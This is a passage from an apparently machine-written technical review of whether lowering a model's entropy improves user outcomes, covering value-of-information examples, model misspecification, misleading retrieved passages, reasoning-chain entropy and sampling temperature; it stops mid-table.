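Information gain can do better than the one-step value when the assistant can ask several questions. Suppose an assistant must guess among 1,024 equally likely options after one yes-or-no question. A question that splits the options in half gains 1 bit and raises the chance of a correct guess from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 512. Asking about a single option ("Is it this one?") gains only 0.011 bits but raises the chance by the same amount. If the assistant can ask ten questions, halving the options each time identifies the target with certainty, while asking about ten single options leaves it with about a 1% chance of guessing correctly. Entropy reduction is therefore a reasonable guide when the aim is to identify the target and several more questions will follow, but a poor one when the assistant is about to answer.

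### When mistakes differ in cost

Often the second-best dish is nearly as good as the best. Simple regret measures this: it is the value of the best available option minus the value of the option the assistant chose. Write m(a) for the expected value of option a under present beliefs, and m(a | c) for its expected value after the answer c. Tuisov shows that the value of a question is then

Σ p(c) max m(a | c) − max m(a).

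The expected value of the best option in hindsight is the same in the expected regret before and after the question. It cancels when one regret is subtracted from the other, leaving only the change in the expected value of the chosen option. Researchers who design experiments for optimisation call this change the knowledge gradient.

Suppose the user would rate the curry at 6 out of 10, and would rate the salmon at 10 or 0 with equal probability. Without asking, the assistant suggests the curry and expects a rating of 6. If it asks a question that settles how good the salmon would be, it gets a 10 half the time and a 6 otherwise, for an average of 8, so the question is worth 2 points. If the user would rate the curry at 9.9 instead, the same question raises the average to 9.95 and is worth 0.05 points. In both cases the question removes 1 bit of uncertainty about which dish is best.

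Tuisov proves that this gap has no limit. For any positive fraction, however small, there is a problem in which the question with the greatest information gain is worth less than that fraction of the best question's value. The proof uses a problem with two unknown facts, which could arise when an assistant books a restaurant table. The user is equally likely to want a window table or a booth. The assistant is 90% sure that they mean this Friday, with a 10% chance that they mean the next. A booking on the wrong date ruins the evening, while the wrong kind of table matters only 2% as much.

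Asking about the table gains 1 bit, while asking about the date gains 0.469 bits because the assistant is already fairly sure of the date. Maximizing information gain therefore means asking about the table. If we scale the losses so that getting both facts wrong gives a loss of 1, a wrong date contributes 1/1.02 and a wrong table 0.02/1.02. Without asking, the assistant gets the date wrong 10% of the time and the table wrong 50% of the time. Asking about the date therefore reduces expected loss by 0.1/1.02 = 0.098, and asking about the table reduces it by 0.5 × 0.02/1.02 = 0.0098. By this measure the date question is ten times as useful, and it would be a hundred times as useful if the table's weight were 0.002 instead of 0.02.

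In this example, the probabilities are correct, the questions are equally burdensome, and the target is exactly what the assistant has to get right. Choosing a relevant target is therefore not enough to make entropy reduction a reliable stand-in for utility, because entropy depends only on how probable the mistakes are, not on how much harm they do.

Tuisov's result proves that bad rankings exist, and has no bearing on how common they are. The same formulas show how lopsided the stakes have to be in this case:

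| Weight on the table, relative to the date | Value of asking about the table (1 bit) | Value of asking about the date (0.469 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0098 | 0.098 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Choosing by information gain gives the better question whenever the table matters more than a fifth as much as the date. This method should work fairly well for requests whose details matter about equally, such as the features of a phone, and badly for requests that combine matters of taste with an unlikely but serious misunderstanding.

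### How little information limits value

Although a large information gain guarantees nothing, a small one does limit what a question can be worth. Tuisov proves that the one-step value of a question is at most

L √(I/2),

where L is the greatest possible loss and I is the information gain in nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits. The theorem assumes that the loss lies between zero and L and depends on the world only through the target.

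The proof takes three steps. If an answer changes the probability of every event by at most d, then the lowest expected loss the assistant can achieve changes by at most L times d. Pinsker's inequality limits d to the square root of half the KL divergence between the new and old beliefs. The average KL divergence over answers is the information gain, so because the square root is concave, the average change in loss is at most L times the square root of half the information gain.

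In the game of Twenty Questions from the first section, asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal gained 0.01 bits. By Tuisov's bound, that question can raise the chance of an immediate correct guess by at most six percentage points. A designer can use the bound to screen out questions. If the burden of a question on the user equals a tenth of the greatest possible loss, any question that gains less than about 0.03 bits isn't worth asking, unless it makes a valuable follow-up possible.

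The bound is too loose to rank the remaining questions. In the booking example, it caps the table question at 0.59 and the date question at 0.40, although the date question's actual value is ten times higher (0.098 versus 0.0098). The bound also shrinks slowly, falling only by a factor of 10 when the information gain falls by a factor of 100.

If the target does not determine the loss, a report can be valuable without giving any information about the target. Suppose two routes home are equally likely to be the quicker one. On half of days, a driver learns from a traffic report that the coast road will be ten minutes slower if it is the slower route, and the inland road one minute slower if it is. On the other half, the two delays are swapped. The report contains no information about which route is quicker, but the driver should still use it to take the road that can lose only one minute.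 The average delay is then 0.5 minutes, compared with 2.75 minutes without the report. If the designer takes "which route is quicker" as the target, the information gain is zero and the value is 2.25 minutes. Tuisov's remedy is to enlarge the target until it determines the loss, which here means including the size of the delay.

### A confident model that is wrong

In all these examples the assistant's probabilities were correct. Suppose now that half of a group of users want the risotto and half want the curry, and that the assistant correctly starts at 50/50 for one of them. It then retrieves an old review in which this user praised a risotto. The review has no bearing on what the user wants tonight, but the assistant treats it as strong evidence and moves to an overconfident 90/10. Its entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.469 bits, while its expected log loss rises from 1 bit to 1.737 bits. These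 are the numbers from the spice example in reverse, where good evidence corrected an overconfident forecast and raised entropy.

Catanach and Das (2023), in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, propose a measure that gets the sign right. They judge a change of belief by the true distribution q:

Σ q(t) log₂ (p_after(t) / p_before(t)).

For the risotto review this is 0.5 × log₂ (0.9/0.5) + 0.5 × log₂ (0.1/0.5) = −0.737 bits, the negative of the rise in log loss. Calculated from the model's own probabilities, the gain is 0.531 bits. Replacing entropy reduction with the KL divergence between the new and old beliefs doesn't help, because the divergence is also 0.531 bits here.

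Nobody knows q, so Catanach and Das suggest checking a set of plausible alternatives or measuring how much the result changes when the model is slightly wrong. They tried the second approach on a simplified model of an F-16 aircraft, choosing which combination of motions an extra sensor should record. The designs differed much more in their sensitivity to modelling errors than in their expected information gain, so giving up a little expected information made the design considerably more robust.

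A system that chooses its own questions uses its model both to predict the answers and to update on them. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* that this makes expected information gain especially fragile, since a wrong model can favour experiments that look highly informative but turn out not to be. The review *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) adds that these methods capture uncertainty within a model but not about whether the model is right. They occasionally get stuck repeating nearly the same query.

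Miscalibration doesn't change the ranking of passages if it is the same for all of them. If every candidate passage left the assistant overconfident by 0.4 bits, the passage with the lowest entropy would still have the lowest log loss. When the error varies between passages, choosing the lowest entropy tends to favor the passages whose loss the model underestimates most. If ten passages are equally useful and the model's estimates of the remaining loss err at random in both directions, the system will pick the passage with the largest underestimate, which tends to grow as more candidates are added.

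Abdulsamad and colleagues assume that the true process may differ from the model by up to a set KL divergence, and they look for the experiment with the best worst-case gain. Part of their solution is to weaken the update by raising the likelihood of the evidence to a power α between 0 and 1. In the risotto example, the assistant treated the review as nine times likelier from someone who wants the risotto tonight. With α = 0.5, it would use the square root of nine, which is three, and move only to 75/25. Its log loss would then rise to 1.208 bits instead of 1.737.

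This caution makes the forecast less accurate when the evidence is good. If 90% of the people with such a review did want the risotto, the cautious forecast would have a log loss of 0.574 bits, compared with 0.469 for the full update. The designer must choose α before seeing how reliable the model is, and Abdulsamad and colleagues describe that choice as a modelling assumption, much like the choice of starting probabilities.

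### Does the scoring-rule argument survive a wrong model?

*Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* gives the most direct defence of entropy reduction with an imperfect model. It concludes that, because uncertainty measures are paired with proper scoring rules, choosing questions to reduce uncertainty aligns with evaluating the resulting forecasts by the corresponding score, "even under model misspecification."

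Entropy and log loss are paired, but they can move in opposite directions, as they do in the risotto example. The model's entropy weights the possible losses by the model's own probabilities, while an evaluation weights them by what people actually answer. Log loss is still a suitable test for a system that minimises entropy. It lets a designer detect the problem after collecting real answers, but it doesn't prevent the system from choosing the wrong questions in the meantime.

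The paper's experiments are a good test. The researchers modelled survey respondents using 2,058 personas, profiles based on real people, and had GPT-5-mini estimate how each persona would answer. The system asked a respondent some of 86 questions about values and beliefs, then predicted the answers to five others. One method used the same fixed list of questions for everyone, while another chose each question based on the person's earlier answers. Both chose questions to minimise the expected entropy of the five predictions.

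When the researchers generated respondents from the model itself, so that the model was correct, theory and results agreed. After 20 questions the adaptive method had a log loss of 1.043 and the fixed list 1.074, and more questions kept improving both. Results for 17,692 real respondents to an international survey were different:

| Log loss for real respondents after: | 5 questions | 10 | 20 | 50 | 86 |
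|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 1.033 | 1.022 | 1.010 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Fixed list | 1.039 | 1.020 | 0.977 | 0.988 | 0.998 |
| Adaptive questions | 1.019 | 1.006 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

With the fixed list, the predictions were best after 20 questions, and the remaining 66 answers made them worse. More answers can't, on average, worsen the predictions of a model that updates correctly. The ranking of the two methods also reversed at 20 questions. The paper's explanation is that the adaptive method can settle on the wrong personas early and then pick questions that refine the mistake.

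Overconfidence made the damage much worse. In a further test on 10,000 real respondents, the researchers replaced each persona's estimated probabilities with a 90% probability on a single answer. The fixed-list method's log loss rose from 1.029 after five questions to 1.472 after 86, whereas with the original probabilities it fell from 1.022 to 0.979.

The results also give some support to entropy reduction. Adaptive questions clearly beat random ones after five and ten questions, even though the model was wrong. This part of the table matters more to most designers, because an assistant rarely asks more than a handful of questions. But the results measure log loss, and no respondent received a recommendation or any other service based on the predictions.

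### Building the entropy from the user's own loss

The best reply to the counterexamples with calibrated models is to keep the method and change the entropy. Neiswanger, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing Bayesian Optimization with Decision-theoretic Entropies*, do this with DeGroot's generalised entropy, the lowest expected loss that any available response can achieve. If ℓ(a, t) is the loss from response a when the truth is t, the entropy of the beliefs p is

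h(p) = min Σ p(t) ℓ(a, t),

with the minimum taken over the responses a. The system then picks the question with the largest expected reduction in h, which is the value of information.

The new entropy fixes the earlier failures. With zero-one loss, h is one minus the highest probability, as *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning* (2020) also derives. The spice question leaves the expected value of h at 0.1 and so scores zero, while the lunch question lowers it to 0.07. In the booking example, the date question scores 0.098 and the table question 0.0098. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) concludes more generally that two people facing different decisions may need different uncertainty measures for the same beliefs. For example, someone who needs a single number and whose loss is the squared error should use variance.

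To build this entropy, a designer has to know which responses are possible. Neiswanger and colleagues give the example of someone who can submit several guesses and benefits only from the best one. If the dinner assistant can show two of its four dishes, asking whether the user is vegetarian raises the chance of including the right dish from 50% to 100%. If it can show only one, the question raises the chance from 25% to 50%. The information gain is 1 bit either way, but the question is twice as useful when the assistant can show two dishes.

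The designer also has to know the loss, which is harder. *From Questions to Decisions*, a benchmark for AI agents that ask people for information, shows how much is possible once someone has written down the loss.

*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) sets up each decision as an optimisation problem, so a solver can compute how much worse the plan could be if a given fact stays hidden. Some hidden facts don't affect the best plan, so asking about them has no value, however uncertain they are. Few ordinary requests come with an optimisation problem, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* concedes that the right loss can be hard to know in practice.

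An assistant that talks to people has even more requirements. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides between asking and acting by estimating the value of each. It needs a set of possible user intents with weights, a model of how a user with each intent would reply, a score for each response under each intent, and a penalty for taking the user's time. It also needs to account for whether the user can easily correct a bad answer, since a correction may be less trouble than a question. The system gets the intents, replies and scores from a language model, so an error in any of them carries through to the estimated value.

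Rough knowledge of the loss may be enough to rank questions. In the booking example, a designer who knows only that the kind of table matters less than a fifth as much as the date will choose the right question. Deciding whether to ask at all requires more knowledge, because the designer must compare the value of the answer with the burden of interrupting the user.

Even a loss function that exactly matches what the user cares about doesn't correct the model's probabilities. In the umbrella decision from the previous section, the loss is 1 for carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 3 for being caught in the rain without one. Suppose the true chance of rain is 50% and the model's initial forecast is the same. The model advises carrying the umbrella, and h is 0.5. Misleading context then lowers the forecast to 10%, so the model advises leaving the umbrella at home, and h falls to 3 × 0.1 = 0.3.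 But the user's actual expected loss triples, from 0.5 to 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* therefore treats a model's uncertainty as an estimate of its performance, with no general guarantee of accuracy. Its simulations show that these estimates can be wrong even in very simple settings. With little training data, models that updated exactly still gave wrong estimates of how far their entropy would eventually fall, because they were simulating data they had not yet learned to predict. The errors shrank as the data grew. The paper concludes that evaluation has to use something outside the model. In the umbrella example, that would be a record of which days it rained.

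## Tests with known answers: does context that lowers entropy make answers more correct?

Benchmark questions have known answers, so researchers can compare a model's confidence with whether it is correct. The basic experiment keeps the question fixed and varies the context. Soudani and colleagues use the example "What is the name of Manchester United's stadium?" A researcher could ask this with no passage, then with one that names Old Trafford, one about an unrelated subject, and one that wrongly names Wembley. Each time, the researcher records the model's uncertainty and whether its answer is right. If entropy reduction is a good stand-in for utility, at least for a user who wants the right answer, the passages that lower entropy most should also produce correct answers most often.

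Many studies report the result as an AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The two answers usually belong to different questions, so the AUROC can overstate how well entropy works for choosing context. If a model is confident and right on easy questions but uncertain and wrong on hard ones, the AUROC will be high even if entropy doesn't identify which of ten passages would help with a particular question.

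### Accurate and misleading passages

In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) tested three models (Qwen2.5-7B, Fanar1-9b and Gemma3-12B) on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions. The models answered each question with no passage, with an accurate passage and with a misleading one, which a language model had written by adding plausible errors to the accurate passage. The researchers sampled 15 answers per question under each condition and used a language model to check them against the answer key. Often, nearly all 15 answers were correct with the accurate passage and wrong with the misleading one. Results without a passage fell in between.

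Their uncertainty measure was not Shannon entropy. It uses logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token. If a₁ to a_K are the K highest logits, the uncertainty is

K / Σ (a_k + 1),

which is low when the scores are high. Adding the same amount to every logit lowers this measure but leaves the probabilities, and so the entropy, unchanged.

Uncertainty fell in all three models when an accurate passage turned mostly wrong answers into mostly right ones. When a misleading passage turned mostly right answers into mostly wrong ones, the uncertainty scores became more concentrated at low values, even though they should have risen. This effect was strongest in Gemma, and the average shift in Fanar was modest. The scores describe only the most confident tokens in each answer. Because the analysis covers only questions on which the passage reversed the result,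 it shows that confident errors occur but not how common they are.

In one example, Zhou and colleagues ask Qwen2.5-7B who the president of the United States is. Without a passage, it gives the outdated answer "Joe Biden". Given a passage in which an invented "Oliver Trump" won the 2024 election, it answers with that name. Converting the five logits they list for each case into probabilities shows that Shannon entropy also fell in this example, from about 0.14 bits to almost zero.

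*MisleadQA* (2026) tested six models, each on questions it had answered correctly without context. When given false context, the models switched to the wrong answer it suggested in 75% of cases. When given true context that did not apply to the question, they did so in 29% of cases, but much of that average comes from one model, OLMo-2-13B, which had a rate of 73%. The other five averaged 21%.

Small models seem to be easily misled by a false passage when they do answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) examined 2,350 answers that Qwen, Phi and Llama models gave after reading such a passage. The models repeated the false name or fact planted in the passage in 59.6% of these answers and gave the correct answer from memory in only 4.3%. The rest were other errors. These percentages exclude cases where a model declined to answer, and like the MisleadQA figures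 they measure correctness, not entropy.

### How uncertainty should move

Soudani and colleagues wrote down five rules, which they call axioms, for how uncertainty should change when a model receives a document. They assume the document is accurate and does not contradict itself. Four of the rules depend on what happens to the answer and appear in the table below. Under the fifth, uncertainty should stay about the same if the document is irrelevant and the answer does not change.

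The tests covered seven uncertainty measures on Llama2-chat 7B and Mistral-7B, using 3,000 questions each from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, with ten sampled answers per question. The table gives the percentage of cases that followed each rule for Llama2-chat on PopQA, with documents from a standard retriever. The last column shows results for a measure based on how many different meanings the sampled answers have.

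| Effect of the document on the answer | Uncertainty should | Predictive entropy | Semantic entropy | Number of meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays correct | fall | 66% | 72% | 55% |
| Stays wrong | rise | 42% | 32% | 7% |
| Changes from wrong to correct | fall | 88% | 94% | 93% |
| Changes from correct to wrong | rise | 38% | 29% | 21% |

None of the seven measures satisfied all five rules, and all did badly on the two that require uncertainty to rise, with some exceptions. On TriviaQA, for example, Llama2-chat's predictive entropy rose from 0.95 to 1.33 nats when documents from a keyword-based retriever changed its answers from correct to wrong.

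A fall in semantic entropy can be weak evidence that a document improved an answer. Semantic entropy fell in 94% of the cases where a document corrected an answer, but it also did not rise in 71% of the cases where a document spoiled one. Suppose a retriever corrects 100 answers and spoils 10. A designer who keeps only the documents that do not raise semantic entropy will keep about 94 of the corrections and 7 of the spoiled answers. About 93% of the remaining changes are improvements, compared with 91% before filtering, so most of the success comes from the retriever.

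Irrelevant documents often lowered uncertainty too. On PopQA, they reduced average predictive entropy from 1.29 to 1.11 nats for Llama2-chat and from 1.51 to 0.94 for Mistral, without making the answers more accurate. On TriviaQA, however, they raised Llama2-chat's average from 1.14 to 1.42. Surprisingly, on the PopQA questions where Llama2-chat's answer stayed the same, average entropy rose slightly, from 0.897 to 0.909, so the overall fall must come from questions on which an irrelevant document changed the answer.

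### Choosing between passages

Some studies find a close relationship between low entropy and good answers. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) found a correlation of 0.85 between token entropy and hallucination rate in 2,000 retrieval-based answers. When entropy was below 0.6, 94% of the answers were factually grounded. When it was above 1.8, 72% contained hallucinations. This supports using entropy to decide which answers to double-check. But the study compared answers to different questions, so it doesn't show that the passage that produces the lowest entropy is the best one for a given question.

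Its researchers also inspected 100 high-entropy failures and traced 67% of them to passages that were on topic but factually contradictory. Bad passages therefore don't always produce confident errors. Because the researchers inspected only high-entropy failures, they would have missed any confident errors.

In *A Context-Aware Dual-Metric Framework for Confidence Estimation in Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhang and Kao (2025) measured the entropy reduction directly, by sampling ten answers with a passage and ten without it and taking the difference in semantic entropy. They tested Llama-3-8B and Qwen-14B on five datasets: CoQA, SQuAD and QuAC for general reading comprehension, BioASQ for biomedical questions, and EduQG for educational ones. The size of the reduction predicted correctness with an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.89.

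These are good results, but Yuan and colleagues kept only questions whose answers were explicitly in the passage. When every passage contains the answer, a large drop in entropy suggests that the model has found it. The experiment doesn't test what happens when the passage is wrong. They also point out that a passage may leave entropy unchanged because the model already knows the answer, as with the name of the ocean off Southern California. Entropy reduction is then weak evidence of whether the answer is correct, though it correctly indicates that the passage wasn't needed.

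In *LODESTAR*, Hsu, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested entropy as a way to choose among retrieved passages, as a retrieval system must. For each of 5,008 questions from five datasets, they retrieved ten passages, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer from each one separately, and kept the answer whose tokens had the lowest entropy. An existing method, IGP, selects the passage that reduces entropy most. The starting entropy is the same for all ten passages, so IGP also chooses the one that gives the lowest entropy.

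The rule improved the answers. Their average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the answer key, was 0.515, compared with 0.477 when the model used the passage the retriever ranked first. Still, 59.6% of the answers the rule selected did not match the key exactly. The rule also did not help the system avoid misleading passages. It selected one for 30.3% of questions, slightly more than the 28.9% expected from picking one of the ten passages at random. The F1 gain and the rate of misleading passages are measured against different baselines, and they are compatible if low entropy helps the system avoid passages that are unhelpful but not misleading.

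In one example, the model's entropy was 0.0013 after it read a misleading passage and 0.0021 after it read one that supported the correct answer. Both values are close to zero, but the rule picks the misleading passage because it gives the lower entropy.

Better retrieval does not necessarily solve the problem. In the retrieval systems that Hsu and colleagues compared, 20.3% to 35.0% of the top ten passages were misleading, and adding a re-ranking model increased the share. A passage that answers the question wrongly may look more relevant than one that doesn't answer it at all. Improving the retriever may therefore give an entropy-based selector more passages that make the model confident in a wrong answer.

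### Correct answers that look uncertain

Entropy can also make a correct answer look less reliable than it is. *INTRYGUE* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) traces this to two parts of a language model that affect entropy in opposite directions when the model copies from a passage.

Induction heads copy by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and raising the score of the word that followed it. If a passage mentions "Old Trafford" and the model has just written "Old", an induction head will raise the score of "Trafford". This concentrates probability on one word, which lowers entropy.

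But induction heads also activate entropy neurons, units in the model's last layer that hardly favour one word over another. These neurons increase the number by which the model divides its internal values before scoring the words, which brings the scores closer together. For example, if two words have scores of 4 and 2, their probabilities are 88% and 12%, and the entropy is 0.53 bits. If the scores shrink to 2 and 1, the probabilities become 73% and 27%, and the entropy rises to 0.84 bits, but the model's most likely answer stays the same.

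To measure the overall effect of copying, Bazarova and colleagues disabled the ten strongest induction heads while the model produced correct CoQA answers that relied heavily on those heads. They replaced each head's output with its average value. Entropy rose sharply, much more than when they disabled ten random heads. Copying therefore lowers entropy overall. The entropy neurons cancel part of that reduction, but a copied answer doesn't necessarily end up with more entropy than the model had without the passage.

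Disabling induction heads also reduced the activity of the entropy neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, as the explanation predicts. The evidence that these neurons then raise entropy is less clear. If they do, disabling them should lower entropy. According to the paper's text, disabling them increased entropy, but the caption of the accompanying plot defines the change in a way that implies a decrease.

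The false alarms are easier to observe. For some answers from Qwen3-8B on CoQA, high entropy suggested a hallucination, but the activity of the induction heads suggested that the model was using the passage. Only 8.1% of these answers were hallucinations. Bazarova and colleagues therefore multiply entropy by a measure of how inactive the induction heads are, which lowers the uncertainty score when the model is copying.

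They tested this score on six models with 4 to 13 billion parameters and on four sets of question-answering and summarisation tasks. On long answers that three of the models gave to MS MARCO questions, the score detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.77, compared with 0.62 to 0.65 for entropy averaged over the answer's length. On the short answers in CoQA, the correction made little difference, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.82 compared with 0.74 to 0.83 for averaged entropy.

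Models copy from false passages too, so this correction can't identify a misleading one. Bazarova and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures faithfulness to the passage and will indicate low uncertainty when a model copies an error. For a designer worried about misleading documents, the correction could make matters worse by lowering the estimated uncertainty of answers copied from them.

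### Scoring context by whether it helps

A helpful passage and a misleading one can reduce entropy equally by shifting the probabilities the same amount in opposite directions. Kim (2026), in *Entropic Context Shaping*, calls this the direction problem and illustrates it with the 2021 Super Bowl, which was held in Tampa. Suppose a model gives Tampa and Glendale a probability of 50% each. An accurate passage raises Tampa to 80%, while a false one raises Glendale to 80%. Either way, entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, and the KL divergence from the old probabilities to the new is the same.

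Kim's solution is to score a passage by the change in the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, minus an optional penalty for the passage's length:

log P(correct answer, with the passage) − log P(correct answer, without it) − λ × length.

With logarithms to base 2 and no penalty, the accurate passage scores log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.68 bits and the false one scores log₂(0.2/0.5) = −1.32 bits. This score is the reduction in log loss on that question. It equals the measure from Catanach and Das when the true distribution gives the correct answer a probability of 1. Calculating the score requires knowing the correct answer.

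Kim's experiments gave mixed results. In one, the task was to find the turns in a long conversation that contained the evidence for an answer. On 200 questions from the LoCoMo dataset, the method had an F1 score of 0.265 with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.020 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.154 for simple word matching. On 100 questions from LongMemEval, which required choosing whole conversation sessions, it scored about 0.15 with either model, while word matching scored 0.649.

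These results are weak evidence about the signed score, because Kim describes the experiments as using KL divergence, which ignores the direction of the change. When the correct answer is unknown, Kim proposes asking the language model whether the passage is accurate. The score then depends on the model's own knowledge again, so it is likely to work worst on questions where the model most needs a passage.

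A system can also learn from questions with known answers and apply what it has learned to new ones. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata, 2025), the researchers gave a question-answering model one retrieved passage at a time and scored the passage's utility as

(a + e)/2,

where a is 1 if the resulting answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and e, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the passage supports the answer. They then trained a small model to predict this score from the question and passage alone. For new questions, it needs no answer key. The highest predicted score among the retrieved passages indicates how far to trust the answer.

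The table compares AUROCs for Gemma2-9B on the six test datasets:

| Dataset | Entropy | Semantic entropy | Learned passage utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| WebQuestions | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| SQuAD | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| PopQA | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| RefuNQ | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

The improvement over semantic entropy is largest on RefuNQ, a set of questions about things that do not exist. Models often answer such questions confidently, so their entropy is little help. But with Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, plain entropy did better than learned utility, 0.81 to 0.78.

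Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata also used their scores to re-rank ten retrieved passages, then gave Gemma2-9B only the five, three or one that scored highest. The model answered more accurately than it did with the same number from the top of the retriever's original ranking. This supports using utility scores to choose passages, but the comparison doesn't include a ranking by entropy.

When Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata left out the correctness labels and ranked passages during training only by how well they supported the answer, Gemma2-9B's average AUROC on the development data fell from 0.79 to 0.71. A misleading passage can fully support a wrong answer. Even the formula that combines support with correctness gives such a passage a score of 0.5, the same as a passage that has nothing to do with a correct answer. To strengthen the correctness signal, they added a second training objective that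 depends on correctness alone.

Hsu and colleagues used labelled passages to train a short piece of text, inserted between the passage and the question, to try to raise the model's entropy on misleading passages while keeping it low on supporting ones. They trained it on 1,939 questions, with labels based on the answer key and the judgements of two language models, and then used the same text for every new question. With the text inserted, the lowest-entropy passage was misleading 26.0% of the time, down from 30.3%, and the average F1 score rose from 0.515 to 0.534. Choosing by lowest entropy was now only about three percentage points better than chance at avoiding misleading passages.

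All these methods need labels to learn which direction is correct. The learned predictors need labels only during training, but a predictor trained on encyclopaedia questions may not work on legal or medical ones. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata trained a separate predictor for each question-answering model and dataset. A designer who adopts this approach loses entropy's advantage of needing no labelled answers.

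### Entropy along a chain of reasoning

When a language model writes out its reasoning before answering, each step becomes context for the next. In *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction*, Guo (2025) studied how these steps affect entropy on nearly 5,000 math problems from the MATH dataset. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B generated the solutions. After each step, Guo gave the solution so far to a separate model, Qwen3-8B, and measured that model's average entropy over the tokens of the answer.

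Entropy fell consistently in chains that led to correct answers, and faster than in incorrect chains. In subjects where the models made more mistakes, the entropy of incorrect chains usually stayed flat or rose. In easier subjects it sometimes fell, but remained higher than in correct chains. Guo suggests generating several chains and dropping those whose entropy does not fall.

This is an oracle study, which uses information a working system would not have. Guo measures entropy at each token of the true answer after giving the inspecting model all the earlier tokens of that answer. If the answer is 1/11, for example, the model is given the first part before it predicts the rest. The measurement also compares problems the models solve with problems they fail. The solved problems are probably easier, so some of the difference may reflect how hard the problems are rather than how useful the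 steps are.

In the same paper, Guo calculated the log loss on the true answer after each step. This loss did not differ consistently between correct and incorrect chains, and it was often lower in incorrect ones. If entropy fell because the model was approaching the right answer, the loss should have fallen faster in correct chains. Falling entropy was associated with correct solutions in this experiment, but apparently not because the inspecting model was giving the correct answer more and more probability.

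*ERR+* (2026) found a similar association without giving the model the true answer while measuring entropy. It tracked the entropy of each token in several models' reasoning on mathematics benchmarks, and used the answer key only to sort the reasoning traces by correctness. Entropy fell more sharply in the correct traces. The pattern therefore does not depend entirely on Guo's oracle, though token entropy measures uncertainty about the next token rather than the final answer.

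Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, ask when such a relationship should exist. Their assumption is that, among reasoning steps that lower the entropy of the answer, the average value of

log (probability of a valid answer after the step / probability before it)

is positive. Individual steps can still lower entropy while moving the model towards a wrong answer. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove that a fall in entropy does not imply this condition, so it has to come from somewhere else.

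The paper argues that the link between falling entropy and correct answers comes from training. A model trained to predict text learns how reasoning relates to the answers that follow it, but this doesn't guarantee that those answers are correct. Further training on correct worked solutions links the reasoning to the right answers. The experiments covered 16 models and four benchmarks (GSM8K, SVAMP and MATH for mathematics, and ARC for science questions). In models with only general training, falling entropy did not reliably accompany a higher probability of the correct answer. The relationship was generally stronger after further training, and a controlled fine-tuning experiment showed it emerging during that training. It could weaken again when problems were too difficult for the model.

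This helps explain why entropy can work well for reasoning and fail for retrieved passages. Training on correct solutions shapes the steps a model writes, but it doesn't affect whether a retrieved document is true. A model that has learned to use documents well may follow a false one as readily as a true one.

### What an answer key leaves out

Someone who asks for the name of a stadium mainly needs a correct answer. If a false passage lowers entropy and makes the answer wrong, that person is worse off. Tests with known answers can therefore provide direct counterexamples to the claim that entropy reduction can stand in for user utility.

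Tests with known answers are less able to confirm that entropy reduction tracks user utility, because correctness and utility can differ even for factual questions. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata count a refusal to answer as incorrect, although they consider it an adequate response when no passage contains the information. A user deciding which medicine to take may much prefer "I don't know" to a confident mistake. Scoring by correctness also gives a misnamed singer the same weight as a wrong dose of medicine.

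A correct answer from memory receives full marks even if the retrieved passage contains nothing about it, but a passage that supports the answer would be more useful to someone who needs to check it. Answer keys also require questions with a settled meaning, unlike the earlier question about the ending of *Friday Night Lights*.

Most of these experiments use short questions with one accepted answer, so that answers are easy to check. But personal context often matters for requests that have no single accepted answer. If an assistant learns that someone is vegetarian and suggests a mushroom risotto, there is no answer key for checking whether this was the dinner they wanted.

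## Lowering entropy without adding information: sampling, training and open-ended requests

Telling an assistant that a user is vegetarian gives it new information and also concentrates its probabilities. If its suggestions then improve, either change could be responsible. As a control, researchers can concentrate the probabilities without giving the model any new information about the user or the question. If low entropy were valuable in itself, this should also improve responses.

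### Turning down the temperature

The simplest way to lower entropy without adding information is to lower the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The system divides the model's scores by the temperature T before converting them to probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they sum to 1.

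Suppose the dinner assistant gives the salmon a probability of 50%, the risotto 30% and the curry 20%, and these probabilities match the true frequencies. At a temperature of 0.5, it squares the probabilities to get 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, then divides each square by their sum, 0.38. The fourth column of the table shows the chance of a right suggestion if the assistant picks a dish at random using the new probabilities. The last column shows the result of treating the new probabilities as a forecast.

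| Temperature | Salmon, risotto, curry | Entropy (bits) | Chance of the right dish | Expected log loss (bits) |
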